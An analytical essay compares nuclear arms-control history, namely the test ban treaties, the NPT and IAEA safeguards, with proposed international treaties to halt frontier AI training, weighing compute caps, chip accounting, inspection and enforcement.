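In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, agreeing to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They could check each other's tests from a distance because larger explosions produce stronger seismic signals. The signal's magnitude is roughly a + b × log10(yield in kilotons), where b is about 0.75 and a depends on the rock at the test site and the ground the waves pass through.

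That second number caused years of trouble. American analysts had calibrated their estimates on explosions in Nevada, where the ground absorbs more of the signal than at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so they overestimated Soviet yields. An error of 0.3 in a multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of 375. The treaty was still stuck in the Senate under President Reagan amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

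The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. Its monitoring network will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete, and more than 90 percent of them are ready. The network picks up vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, told Chernenko in the interview *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that it can detect an explosion of 500 tonnes anywhere in the world, half the yield it was designed to detect. He said it would become more sensitive but would never detect explosions with yields close to zero. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to cover those, but none can take place until it is in force. Some 250 experts rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in 2026.

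The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine have not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, 179 countries have ratified the treaty, and the Arms Control Association counts only ten tests since it opened for signature. India and Pakistan each conducted two in 1998, and North Korea conducted six, the last in September 2017.

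This is the more encouraging half of the record for advocates of a halt, since nearly every country has respected a ban that has no legal force. But the ban came only after the main nuclear powers had conducted more than 2,000 tests. A test ban also tends to preserve the lead of whichever country has learned the most. In *Experts* (Losey, 2025), experts said that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. A White House panel of scientists likewise told Eisenhower in 1958 that a ban would leave the United States technically ahead.

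That restraint is now under pressure. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and that later statements from the administration did not settle whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. Russia has said it will test if the United States does (Kommersant, *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*).

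In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, China's old test site. China denies it. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes the seismic data as inconclusive and the accusation as not independently confirmed. NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads, announced that it had set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada on 30 September to improve detection of small tests. Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reports that the experiment imitated a decoupled explosion, which is set off in a large cavity so that less of its energy reaches the rock. Teller warned about this method of cheating in 1958. Better instruments have since reduced the size of the explosion that a cheat could hide, but people can still argue that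 small tests would go undetected.

### Kilotons and FLOP

*If Anyone Builds It* cites the 1963 treaty alongside its proposed limit on training runs. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a better match, because it capped the yield of underground tests and allowed testing to continue below the cap. A training cap of 10^24 FLOP would work the same way on paper, but checking compliance would be quite different.

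An explosion above 150 kilotons produces seismic waves that rivals can record from other continents, and the country responsible can't prevent this. A training run produces no comparable signal. An outside observer can see that a data centre exists and estimate how much power it uses, and so roughly how many chips it contains. But the chips also use power when they answer users' questions. A site with 100,000 H100s could reach the cap in under three hours, so an observer who knew it was busy all year would still know almost nothing about whether its owner had complied.

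So inspectors would have to enter the facilities. The website draft calls for continuous on-site checks at every declared cluster. It lists possible methods, including tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, devices on the chips, and rerunning a declared computation elsewhere to see whether the result matches. Baker likewise distinguishes test bans, which rely mostly on remote sensors, from his proposal for AI rules, which depends on mechanisms built into the chips and on inspections to confirm that nobody has tampered with them.

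Counting is also harder for AI training than for nuclear tests. Even for explosions, negotiators had to decide what counted as a single test, and under the 1974 definition India's three simultaneous explosions on 11 May 1998 count as one. A developer can train a model in stages, months apart and at different sites, or start from weights someone else has published. To add up the operations used in training, inspectors would need to know the model's history as well as what the chips did on a given day.

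A fixed FLOP cap would also become less restrictive over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. The parties would have to keep lowering it, and the lower the cap, the easier a violation would be to hide. A kiloton, by contrast, is the same amount of energy in any decade, although weapon designers could partly get around the 150-kiloton limit by testing a larger warhead at reduced yield.

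A rule closer to the 1963 treaty would limit something visible from outside, such as the construction of data centres above a certain power draw. Satellite images and electricity records could provide much of the evidence needed to check compliance. The rule would be crude, though, because it would restrict the computing available to run existing models, which a halt is supposed to leave in use, and developers could still train models at the sites they already had.

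The negotiators of 1963 got their treaty by leaving out what they couldn't check. The website draft instead requires owners to switch off any cluster if inspectors can't be confident about how it is being used. That makes sense if a single violation could be fatal, but governments would have to accept permanent monitoring at every large data centre, and the 1963 talks on a full test ban broke down over a handful of visits a year. The Soviet Union did admit American inspectors to its missile sites under the INF Treaty, about 25 years after Khrushchev had refused more than three visits a year.

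## The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain between unequal states

The 1963 treaty did not stop China from getting the bomb, and within two years the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating an agreement to directly limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They signed the NPT in 1968. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for pausing AI development, counts the NPT and the IAEA among the strongest precedents for enforceable limits on AI. But the parties to the NPT did not all give up the same thing, which matters a good deal for a halt on AI.

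### What each side promised

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (UNODA) divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states, which built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and all others. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualify as nuclear-weapon states. India first tested in 1974, so it could join as one only if the parties amended the treaty, and each of the five can block an amendment.

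Under Article I, the five promise not to give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any other state build them, but they can still build more for themselves. Under Article II, all the other parties promise not to accept nuclear weapons, build them or seek help in building them. These states may still acquire most of the means to make a weapon, and Robichaud notes in Asterisk that a country can comply with the treaty while coming within "a screw's turn" of a finished one.

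Under Article III, the non-nuclear parties accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material they use for peaceful purposes. The five nuclear-weapon states take on no such duty. Every party keeps an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy under Article IV. Under Article VI, all parties promise to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but the article sets no deadline or numerical targets.

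A party may leave the treaty under Article X if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain those events and give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The treaty originally had a 25-year term. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states lost their best chance to make renewal depend on disarmament.

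### Why the superpowers and the others signed

Kennedy's 1963 warning about 15 to 25 nuclear powers came from a secret study by McNamara. According to Robichaud, McNamara expected that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many others could follow as costs fell.

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, even while they aimed thousands of warheads at each other. More nuclear powers would have meant more regional wars that could turn nuclear, and more allies able to start a nuclear war without consulting them. The Soviet Union was especially anxious to keep the bomb from West Germany. The treaty also required very little sacrifice from the superpowers, since neither wanted to give its weapons to other countries.

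Other countries had more to lose by signing, and their reasons for doing so varied. Allies of the United States got its protection, which Washington made clear they would lose if they built their own bomb. Moscow suppressed nuclear ambitions among its Warsaw Pact allies. Countries without a protector could still gain if their neighbours signed too, because none of them would then have to pay for a regional arms race. Partly for that reason, all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco. The promise of civilian nuclear technology was another incentive to sign.

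### How much of the restraint the treaty caused

Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and nine have them today, because South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989. Kennedy had worried about how many countries would have them in the 1970s, and at the end of that decade about seven did.

The gap between forecast and outcome does not measure what the treaty achieved. Forecasters at the time looked mainly at which countries could build a bomb and assumed those countries would. Robichaud cites a survey by the scholar Moeed Yusuf, who found that the overwhelming majority of studies from 1949 to 1964 treated further spread as inevitable. If most governments never much wanted a bomb, the forecasts were too high from the start, and attributing the gap to the treaty credits it with restraint that would have happened anyway.

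The treaty was also weak when it began. France and China stayed out until 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, all with active weapons programmes, also stayed out at first. Robichaud compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, which marks a boundary but stops nobody. Governments that wanted the bomb could decline to sign, so the signatories' good behaviour partly reflects who chose to join.

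After India's nuclear test in 1974, the CIA listed ten countries that might follow. Exporters tightened their rules, NPT membership grew from 46 to 91 by 1975, and the United States renewed its guarantees to allies. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built nuclear weapons since. Iraq, Libya and Syria pursued them secretly as members of the treaty but failed.

McNamara's list allows a rough test of the explanations. Four of his eight countries (China, Israel, India and South Africa) went on to build the bomb, and none of them had an American guarantee. Of the four that didn't, Japan, West Germany and Australia had a guarantee, while Sweden, which was neutral, did not. Eight cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that American protection mattered more than signing the treaty, at least for countries able to build a bomb quickly.

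Robichaud thinks a shared norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than security guarantees, export controls or the threat of punishment. This claim is harder to test, because a norm is strongest where nobody tries to break it. The treaty probably had most effect on governments that were undecided about building the bomb. It let them show their neighbours that they had renounced it, and it gave other governments a rule to enforce. It did much less to stop governments that were determined to build one.

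### Countries that stayed out and one that left

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they did not violate it by acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States has since treated all three as partners at various times, which weakened the message that staying out has consequences.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. In the early 1990s IAEA inspectors found evidence that it had secretly extracted plutonium. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed only the one remaining day. It tested its first bomb in 2006. North Korea had acquired reactor technology and expertise while it was a member, and the treaty did not require it to give any of that back. The draft AI agreements would close that gap by requiring states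 to give up their chip clusters before withdrawing.

Iran may be the next state to leave the treaty. In September 2026, 130 Iranian lawmakers called for withdrawal under Article X. They complained that Iran had accepted inspections and received neither the promised benefits nor any security (Tehran Times, *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*). Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the decision would depend on American behaviour (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026). The chairman of the Iranian parliament's security commission said the withdrawal bills were ready and awaited a decision by the state (Vestnik Kavkaza, *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*).

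### Disarmament and the 2026 review conference

The five nuclear powers have done less to disarm than the other signatories expected. American and Russian arsenals are far smaller than at their Cold War peak, but China is expanding its forces, and the French president announced in March 2026 that France would do the same, as Perry World House notes.

Non-nuclear states pressed for firmer commitments at the 2026 review conference. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to strip specific commitments from the draft, though they agreed on little else. The UN record of the meeting lists what negotiators removed or weakened, including references to a successor to New START, promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to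 keep their weapons indefinitely.

The conference failed to agree on the draft even after it was cut from 13 pages to eight. The most contentious sentence in the last version was that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. Nuclear powers had blocked agreement at the two previous conferences, the United States in 2015 over a Middle East conference on weapons of mass destruction and Russia in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied.

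*Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) describes support for the treaty as strong in words but weak in follow-through. Nakamitsu warned the nuclear powers that they were wrong to expect other states to keep their side of the bargain regardless. So far, those states have mostly done so. The bargain has lasted more than 50 years even though the nuclear powers have largely not met their main obligation. That might reassure advocates of an AI halt that such treaties can last, but it should also make smaller countries wary of accepting promises to be fulfilled later.

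### Whether the NPT is a precedent for a halt

The NPT let the leading powers keep and improve the weapons they had, while a halt would bind the leaders first, since the United States and China are the countries closest to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge part of this difference, writing that the NPT contains a threat that already exists, while their agreement is meant to prevent one from existing. Article I of their agreement prohibits all parties, without exception, from developing superintelligence.

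Some inequality would remain under a halt. Developers could keep using their existing models, while a country without a frontier model could not train one under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft gives five of the 15 council seats to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Smaller countries would notice that these are also the NPT's five nuclear powers.

Advocates of a halt can answer that the inequality of the NPT strengthens their case. More than 180 states have promised never to build nuclear weapons, and nearly all have kept that promise, even though other countries openly have them. About two dozen of the states that made the promise have some of the means to build a nuclear weapon. If governments accept unequal restraint, they should find it easier to accept a halt on frontier AI that applies to everyone.

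Critics reply that giving up nuclear weapons was easier for countries that another state protected. Germany and Japan renounced the bomb but kept the security it provides, because the United States protected them. No stronger state can offer the United States or China such a guarantee. Countries that gave up weapons without an ally have had mixed experiences. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for economic help and security assurances, some of them from Russia, which later invaded.

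The critics are right about the leading states, but the advocates have a good case for almost all the others, since most NPT members have no nuclear guarantee from an ally and still have not built a bomb. So the treaty is reasonable evidence that a halt backed by pressure and access to existing AI could spread to other countries once Washington and Beijing had agreed on it. It offers very little evidence that the two would agree, because no nuclear power gave up anything comparable when it signed. The superpowers' missile treaties are a better place to look for such evidence.

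### Sanctions and airstrikes

The NPT has no article on punishment. If the IAEA's board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it can refer the case to the Security Council, where each of the five nuclear powers has a veto. The council has imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea. North Korea has carried out five more nuclear tests since the first sanctions against it. Sanctions on Iran helped produce the 2015 deal that limited its enrichment to 3.67 percent, but the United States abandoned the deal in 2018. Robichaud considers the record of sanctions mixed in hard cases but thinks the prospect of them has deterred other countries.

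Some governments have used force instead of relying on the treaty. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor in Iraq, which was a party to the NPT. Israel claimed self-defence, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq, based mainly on enriching uranium. Some historians think the attack pushed Iraq into that programme, while others think it delayed an Iraqi bomb by ten years. Israel also bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria's programme does not seem to have recovered.

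Iran is a much larger test. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites during a 12-day war. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. As a result of the strikes, inspectors also lost most of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear program. Iran has not let the IAEA into the bombed sites since, and has not said what happened to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which would be enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

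In November 2026 the IAEA still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material from peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In September its board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency had also never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025.

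The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil supply used to pass. A ceasefire in April and an interim agreement in June did not hold. As of early December, mediation had largely stalled and Iran was under an American naval blockade, according to The Straits Times' *Iran’s president says country is ready for dialogue with US*.

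Perry World House concludes that attempts to destroy Iran's facilities and to force it to negotiate its programme away have not succeeded so far. The strikes delayed the programme, and Iran has lost its main plants and has no known bomb. But they also left inspectors not knowing where Iran's most dangerous material is, which is enough uranium for ten bombs. Because that uranium is unaccounted for and Iran increasingly wants to leave the NPT, it may be harder to stop than it was before.

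### Military action under the AI draft

The enforcement article in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, "Protective Actions", goes well beyond anything in the NPT. It lets a party act to stop any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence or is breaking the main limits. The options include sabotage through cyberattacks, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, governments must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a regime.

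Any party can make that decision alone. The council reviews the action afterwards and can respond if it finds the action unnecessary or disproportionate, but a challenge inspection needs a majority of the council in advance. On paper, a government could bomb a data centre with fewer formalities than it would need to have it inspected. The drafters presumably wanted speed, but this leaves the most dangerous decision to whichever member is most alarmed.

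The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies when an armed attack occurs, and extends it to pre-emptive action against AI development. *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran*, from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, warns that self-defence against an attack at some indefinite point in the future would be almost the same as preventive war, and is far from the prevailing reading of Article 51. Members might agree to accept such actions among themselves, but non-members would not have agreed to them, and the UN Charter takes precedence over other treaties.

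Yudkowsky had made a similar proposal in a 2023 essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, arguing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor is no legal precedent, because it was unlawful, and that he knew of no treaty permitting force against a non-member that had not attacked first. He nevertheless thought Israel had been right to bomb the reactor. His objection leaves open whether such an attack could ever be wise, but it rules out calling it established practice.

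Escalation is the more serious problem. The draft describes Protective Actions as escalatory, and to address this it has the parties promise not to treat them as provocation or retaliate. That promise is least reliable in the hours after a bombing, and it does not bind countries outside the treaty. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when others bombed their nuclear facilities. Even so, Iran's retaliation disrupted the world's oil supply. Nobody has bombed the weapons programme of an established nuclear power, and the countries best placed to build superintelligence, the United States and China, are nuclear powers.

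Advocates can say that the threat is meant to deter, so that nobody has to carry it out. A state that expected to lose an expensive data centre would have less reason to build one in secret. Advocates also think that superintelligence would kill everyone, in which case even a considerable risk of war might be worth taking. This argument works only if the other government shares that belief. If it thinks the danger is a pretext, it will see an attack on its industry and respond accordingly.

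Under the draft, such an action ends when the treaty's agency certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, when the target verifiably gives up its chips, or when the attacking state decides that the threat has passed. The agency cannot certify anything if the target keeps inspectors out, as Iran has since June 2025. The attacking state would then be judging for itself whether it had succeeded. A strike could destroy chips but miss a copy of the model's weights, much as the strikes on Iran wrecked the centrifuges and left the uranium unaccounted for.

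The Iranian lawmakers also complained that accepting inspections had served only to help enemies identify targets, and this complaint applies to AI. The draft AI treaty requires each country to register the location of every large chip cluster, and it permits other members to bomb clusters. Large data centres are visible from space, so the register would reveal less than it seems to. But a government deciding whether to admit inspectors would have to weigh what else they might learn and who else might use that information.

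## IAEA safeguards and whether chips could be inspected like uranium

Under the draft AI treaties, governments would declare their chip clusters much as they already declare uranium and plutonium to the IAEA. The IAEA's record is therefore some of the best evidence on whether inspectors could keep track of chips.

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, 11 years before they signed the NPT, partly to promote nuclear energy. President Eisenhower had proposed it in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech as a way of sharing civilian nuclear technology. Baker recounts that the first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors, and that governments extended them in stages to all the nuclear facilities a state declares. When negotiators wrote the NPT, they could assign verification to inspectors who were already at work. AI has no such body, as Yudkowsky and Soares note in the If Anyone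 Builds It draft, so their proposed treaty has to create one.

Countries accepted IAEA inspections more readily because they got help with reactors, fuel and training in return. An agency for halting AI would have less to offer. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting members by giving them access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This might appeal to the many countries with few chips of their own, but it would do little for the United States or China, whose consent matters most.

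### How safeguards work

Every non-nuclear member of the NPT must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state first declares its nuclear facilities, apart from mines and a few others, and hands over their floor plans. Inspectors compare the plans with the buildings during and after construction, partly to check that the layout doesn't make it easy to remove material unseen.

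Each plant's operator then keeps accounts of its nuclear material, which the state passes on to the IAEA. For any period, the material unaccounted for is:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A result well above what measurement error could explain suggests that somebody has taken some.

Inspectors check the accounts by counting items, weighing them, taking radiation readings and sending samples to laboratories. A thief could take a lot from a few containers or a little from many, so inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many containers and precise ones of a random sample. Suppose a store holds 500 cans and a thief must skim from ten to get enough for a bomb. If inspectors precisely measured 100 cans chosen at random, they would have about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the ten. The IAEA aims for 90 to 95 percent with the most sensitive material.

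Accounting is less reliable in plants that handle material in bulk. If a plant separated eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 percent, inspectors could not use its accounts alone to rule out the loss of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs.

Seals and cameras help fill such gaps. Once inspectors have measured a container, they can close it with a seal that shows tampering, or leave a camera running in the store. If the seal is intact and the footage shows nobody touching the container, they don't need to measure it again. Each seal has a unique identifier, so a thief can't easily swap in a copy.

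How often IAEA inspectors visit depends on two sets of figures. The first is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing. The second is the timeliness goal, which is how quickly the IAEA wants to detect that a significant quantity is missing. It is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The aim is to find a loss before anyone could turn the material into a weapon.

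Some critics think that a bomb needs only between an eighth and a half of the official quantities. Others point out that modern centrifuges work much faster than those in use when the IAEA set its timeliness goals. The IAEA has responded to the faster centrifuges with some short-notice visits to enrichment plants.

If the figures are inconsistent, the IAEA asks the state to explain, repeats its measurements or requests a special inspection. The director general can report an unresolved case to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries and can refer it to the Security Council. The IAEA can refer a case if it can't verify that the state hasn't diverted nuclear material, even without proof of diversion, but in practice it saves referrals for cases with fairly clear evidence.

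IAEA safeguards are cheap by military standards. Baker puts the agency's verification budget at about $150 million in 2022, and Scher and colleagues count more than 700 declared facilities, so verification costs around $200,000 per facility a year.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Under the standard agreements, inspectors checked what a state declared and had very little power to look for anything else. Baker collects several explanations for why negotiators accepted this serious gap. They expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and they thought most states could not build a self-contained fuel supply. They also considered wide access to a country's territory politically unacceptable, and they had no good method for finding hidden plants anyway.

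Iraq exploited the gap in the 1980s. Inspectors regularly checked the declared material at its main nuclear centre while Iraqi scientists worked on the bomb in neighbouring buildings. No declared material was missing because the secret programme mostly used other material. Inspectors learned how far the programme had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. Rafael Grossi, who later became the IAEA's director general, said that Iraq was to safeguards what Chernobyl was to nuclear safety.

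The IAEA first found that it had unused powers to demand design information earlier and to take environmental samples, which means wiping surfaces with a cloth and testing the cloth for particles of nuclear material. Its members then agreed in 1997 on the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that states can adopt in addition to their original safeguards agreement.

A state with an Additional Protocol must also report its uranium mines, its centrifuge factories, research that uses no nuclear material, and other buildings on the same site as a nuclear plant. Inspectors can visit these at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere else in the country, although a state that can't allow this may offer a nearby location instead.

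Inspectors need to know where to look, and Baker concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies are irreplaceable for this. The IAEA could do little with such a tip under the older agreements, but the Additional Protocol lets it send inspectors to check.

The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and it has not made inspectors certain that states have no undeclared nuclear activities. In 2021, 132 states had both the protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, and the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of them had any such activities.

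### Baker's review of the record

Baker's 2023 review was the fullest comparison at the time of nuclear verification with what AI treaties would need. He wrote it mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, though the views are his own. He examined non-proliferation agreements, missile treaties and test bans, and found that the strongest verification system in wide use for each has had no known major failure.

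Standard safeguards without the Additional Protocol were weaker and missed secret work in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, as well as earlier weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. None of these countries had finished a bomb before it gave up its programme or others found out about it.

Safeguards on declared material have worked much better. Baker knows of no state that tried to divert a significant quantity from a safeguarded facility. Iraq came close. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, but the bombing in January 1991 ended that work.

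Even false declarations can help inspectors. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed acid filtration as the purpose. Syria also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed its suspected reactor. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

A record of no known major failures is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few states have tested the strongest systems. A system that caught only 37 percent of attempts would still catch all three of three attempts about one time in 20. Baker describes the Additional Protocol as nearly untested. The only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under an Additional Protocol is Iran, where inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three sites. A perfectly hidden programme wouldn't appear in the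 record, but Baker doubts there are many, since governments that acquire nuclear weapons usually want their enemies to know.

He thinks the main difficulties of checking rules on large AI training runs would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame, provided that governments and researchers make two preparations.

The first task is to develop chip inspections that are affordable, protect the owners' data and code, and do not help saboteurs. The nuclear record on confidentiality is fairly reassuring. States let the IAEA put cameras near secret centrifuge designs, and in 1998 the agency reported that it knew of no substantiated leak of confidential safeguards information. AI companies have more to lose from a leak, though, because stolen model weights are a finished product, while someone who steals a centrifuge design must still build a plant.

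The second preparation is to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers that governments can easily extend. After Iraq, improvements that needed only a majority vote, such as new inspection equipment, came years sooner than the Additional Protocol, which needed approval in each country. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body change the training caps immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to it.

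Baker was considering rules milder than a halt, such as a requirement to stop training a model once it reaches a certain level of hacking ability. He expects governments to tolerate less cost and intrusion for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, at least until they consider the danger more pressing. His review supports the view that inspectors could check large training runs, but it isn't evidence that governments would accept the much wider monitoring a halt requires.

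### Counting chips

Many accounting methods would work for chips. In both AI drafts, countries update a register every 90 days with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in each cluster. They give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so an owner can't write off chips and secretly keep them. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site.

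Baker sketches a similar system in which inspectors look for chips on their way to undeclared sites, chips already there, and tampering with chips at known sites. He estimates these inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones, or less. His estimate assumes the rules apply only to highly compute-intensive work in data centres. The MIRI agreement applies to every cluster of more than 16 H100s, so inspectors would have far more places to visit.

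Chips are in some ways easier to count than uranium, which moves through an enrichment plant as a gas, but counting them would reveal less. To make a bomb from declared uranium, a state must divert some of it, and inspectors can find the shortage on their next visit. A developer can train a forbidden model without removing any chips, so a later count would not detect the training. Training also leaves nothing like the uranium particles that inspectors collect by swabbing surfaces.

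Accounting for chips shows only where the computing power is. To find out how it was used, inspectors need a record, and Baker suggests building a tamper-evident activity log into each chip. Inspectors would still have to determine from the log whether the chips were training a model or running one.

### Breakout in hours or months

A training run's duration is its total FLOP divided by the number of operations the cluster performs each second. Scher and colleagues use a rate of 990 teraFLOP (9.9 × 10^14 operations) a second for an H100, which they treat as realistic but optimistic for actual training. At that rate, the times are as follows.

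| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

For uranium, breakout time usually means the time needed to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. The state would then still have to build the weapon. American officials intended the 2015 deal with Iran to keep the country's breakout time at about a year, and by 2024 they estimated it at one or two weeks.

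A cluster of 100,000 chips could break the MIRI cap in 2.8 hours, about 1/250 of the IAEA's strictest timeliness goal, so no schedule of visits could catch the violation while it was happening.

But the figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is an estimate of what a bomb requires, while Scher and colleagues deliberately set their cap of 10^24 FLOP below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. They acknowledge that nobody knows where that level is. If the real danger started at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the cap, the same cluster would need 117 days to reach it. Inspectors who read its logs every month would discover the run with about three-quarters of the work still to do.

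Monthly checks would not be enough for much larger sites, since a site with a million H100-equivalents could finish in 12 days. Better algorithms would also shorten the time. If they kept improving threefold a year, the 117 days would fall to about a day and a half after four years.

The size of a violation also affects how well random checks work. Suppose the owner of 100,000 H100s disables the logs on some of them and trains a model in secret for a year. To reach 10^27 FLOP, the owner would need about 32,000 unlogged chips, and inspectors who examined six chips at random would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one unlogged chip. To reach 10^24 FLOP, the owner would need only 32, and inspectors would have to examine about 6,900 chips for the same chance.

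Inspectors could visit most sites periodically as long as a reliable system recorded what the chips did between visits, as the IAEA's cameras and seals do for nuclear sites. The largest sites would probably need continuous monitoring, which the *If Anyone Builds It* draft requires at every declared cluster. Discovering a violation late would also be a bigger problem than it is with uranium. Inspectors who recover stolen uranium can weigh it to check that they have all of it, but they have no equivalent way to check that nobody has kept a copy of a model.

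Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that leaving AI chips in use makes breakout too quick. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to let people keep using existing models and to rely on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules. They would also let the council limit annual chip production so that no country could build up enough capacity for a rapid breakout. The NPT makes a similar compromise by letting members enrich uranium for power stations, which brings them closer to a bomb.

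### What has happened since 2023

Neither of Baker's preparations has got very far. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 CNAS estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms secure against a capable government that feared getting caught, and only months to develop less secure designs. Late in 2025 they knew of no significant progress and thought the estimate of two to five years still held. Once governments had located the existing chips, they might be able to refit them in another one or two years. Until then, inspectors would need ongoing physical access to the chips.

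In July 2026, the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were still asking for tools that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026).

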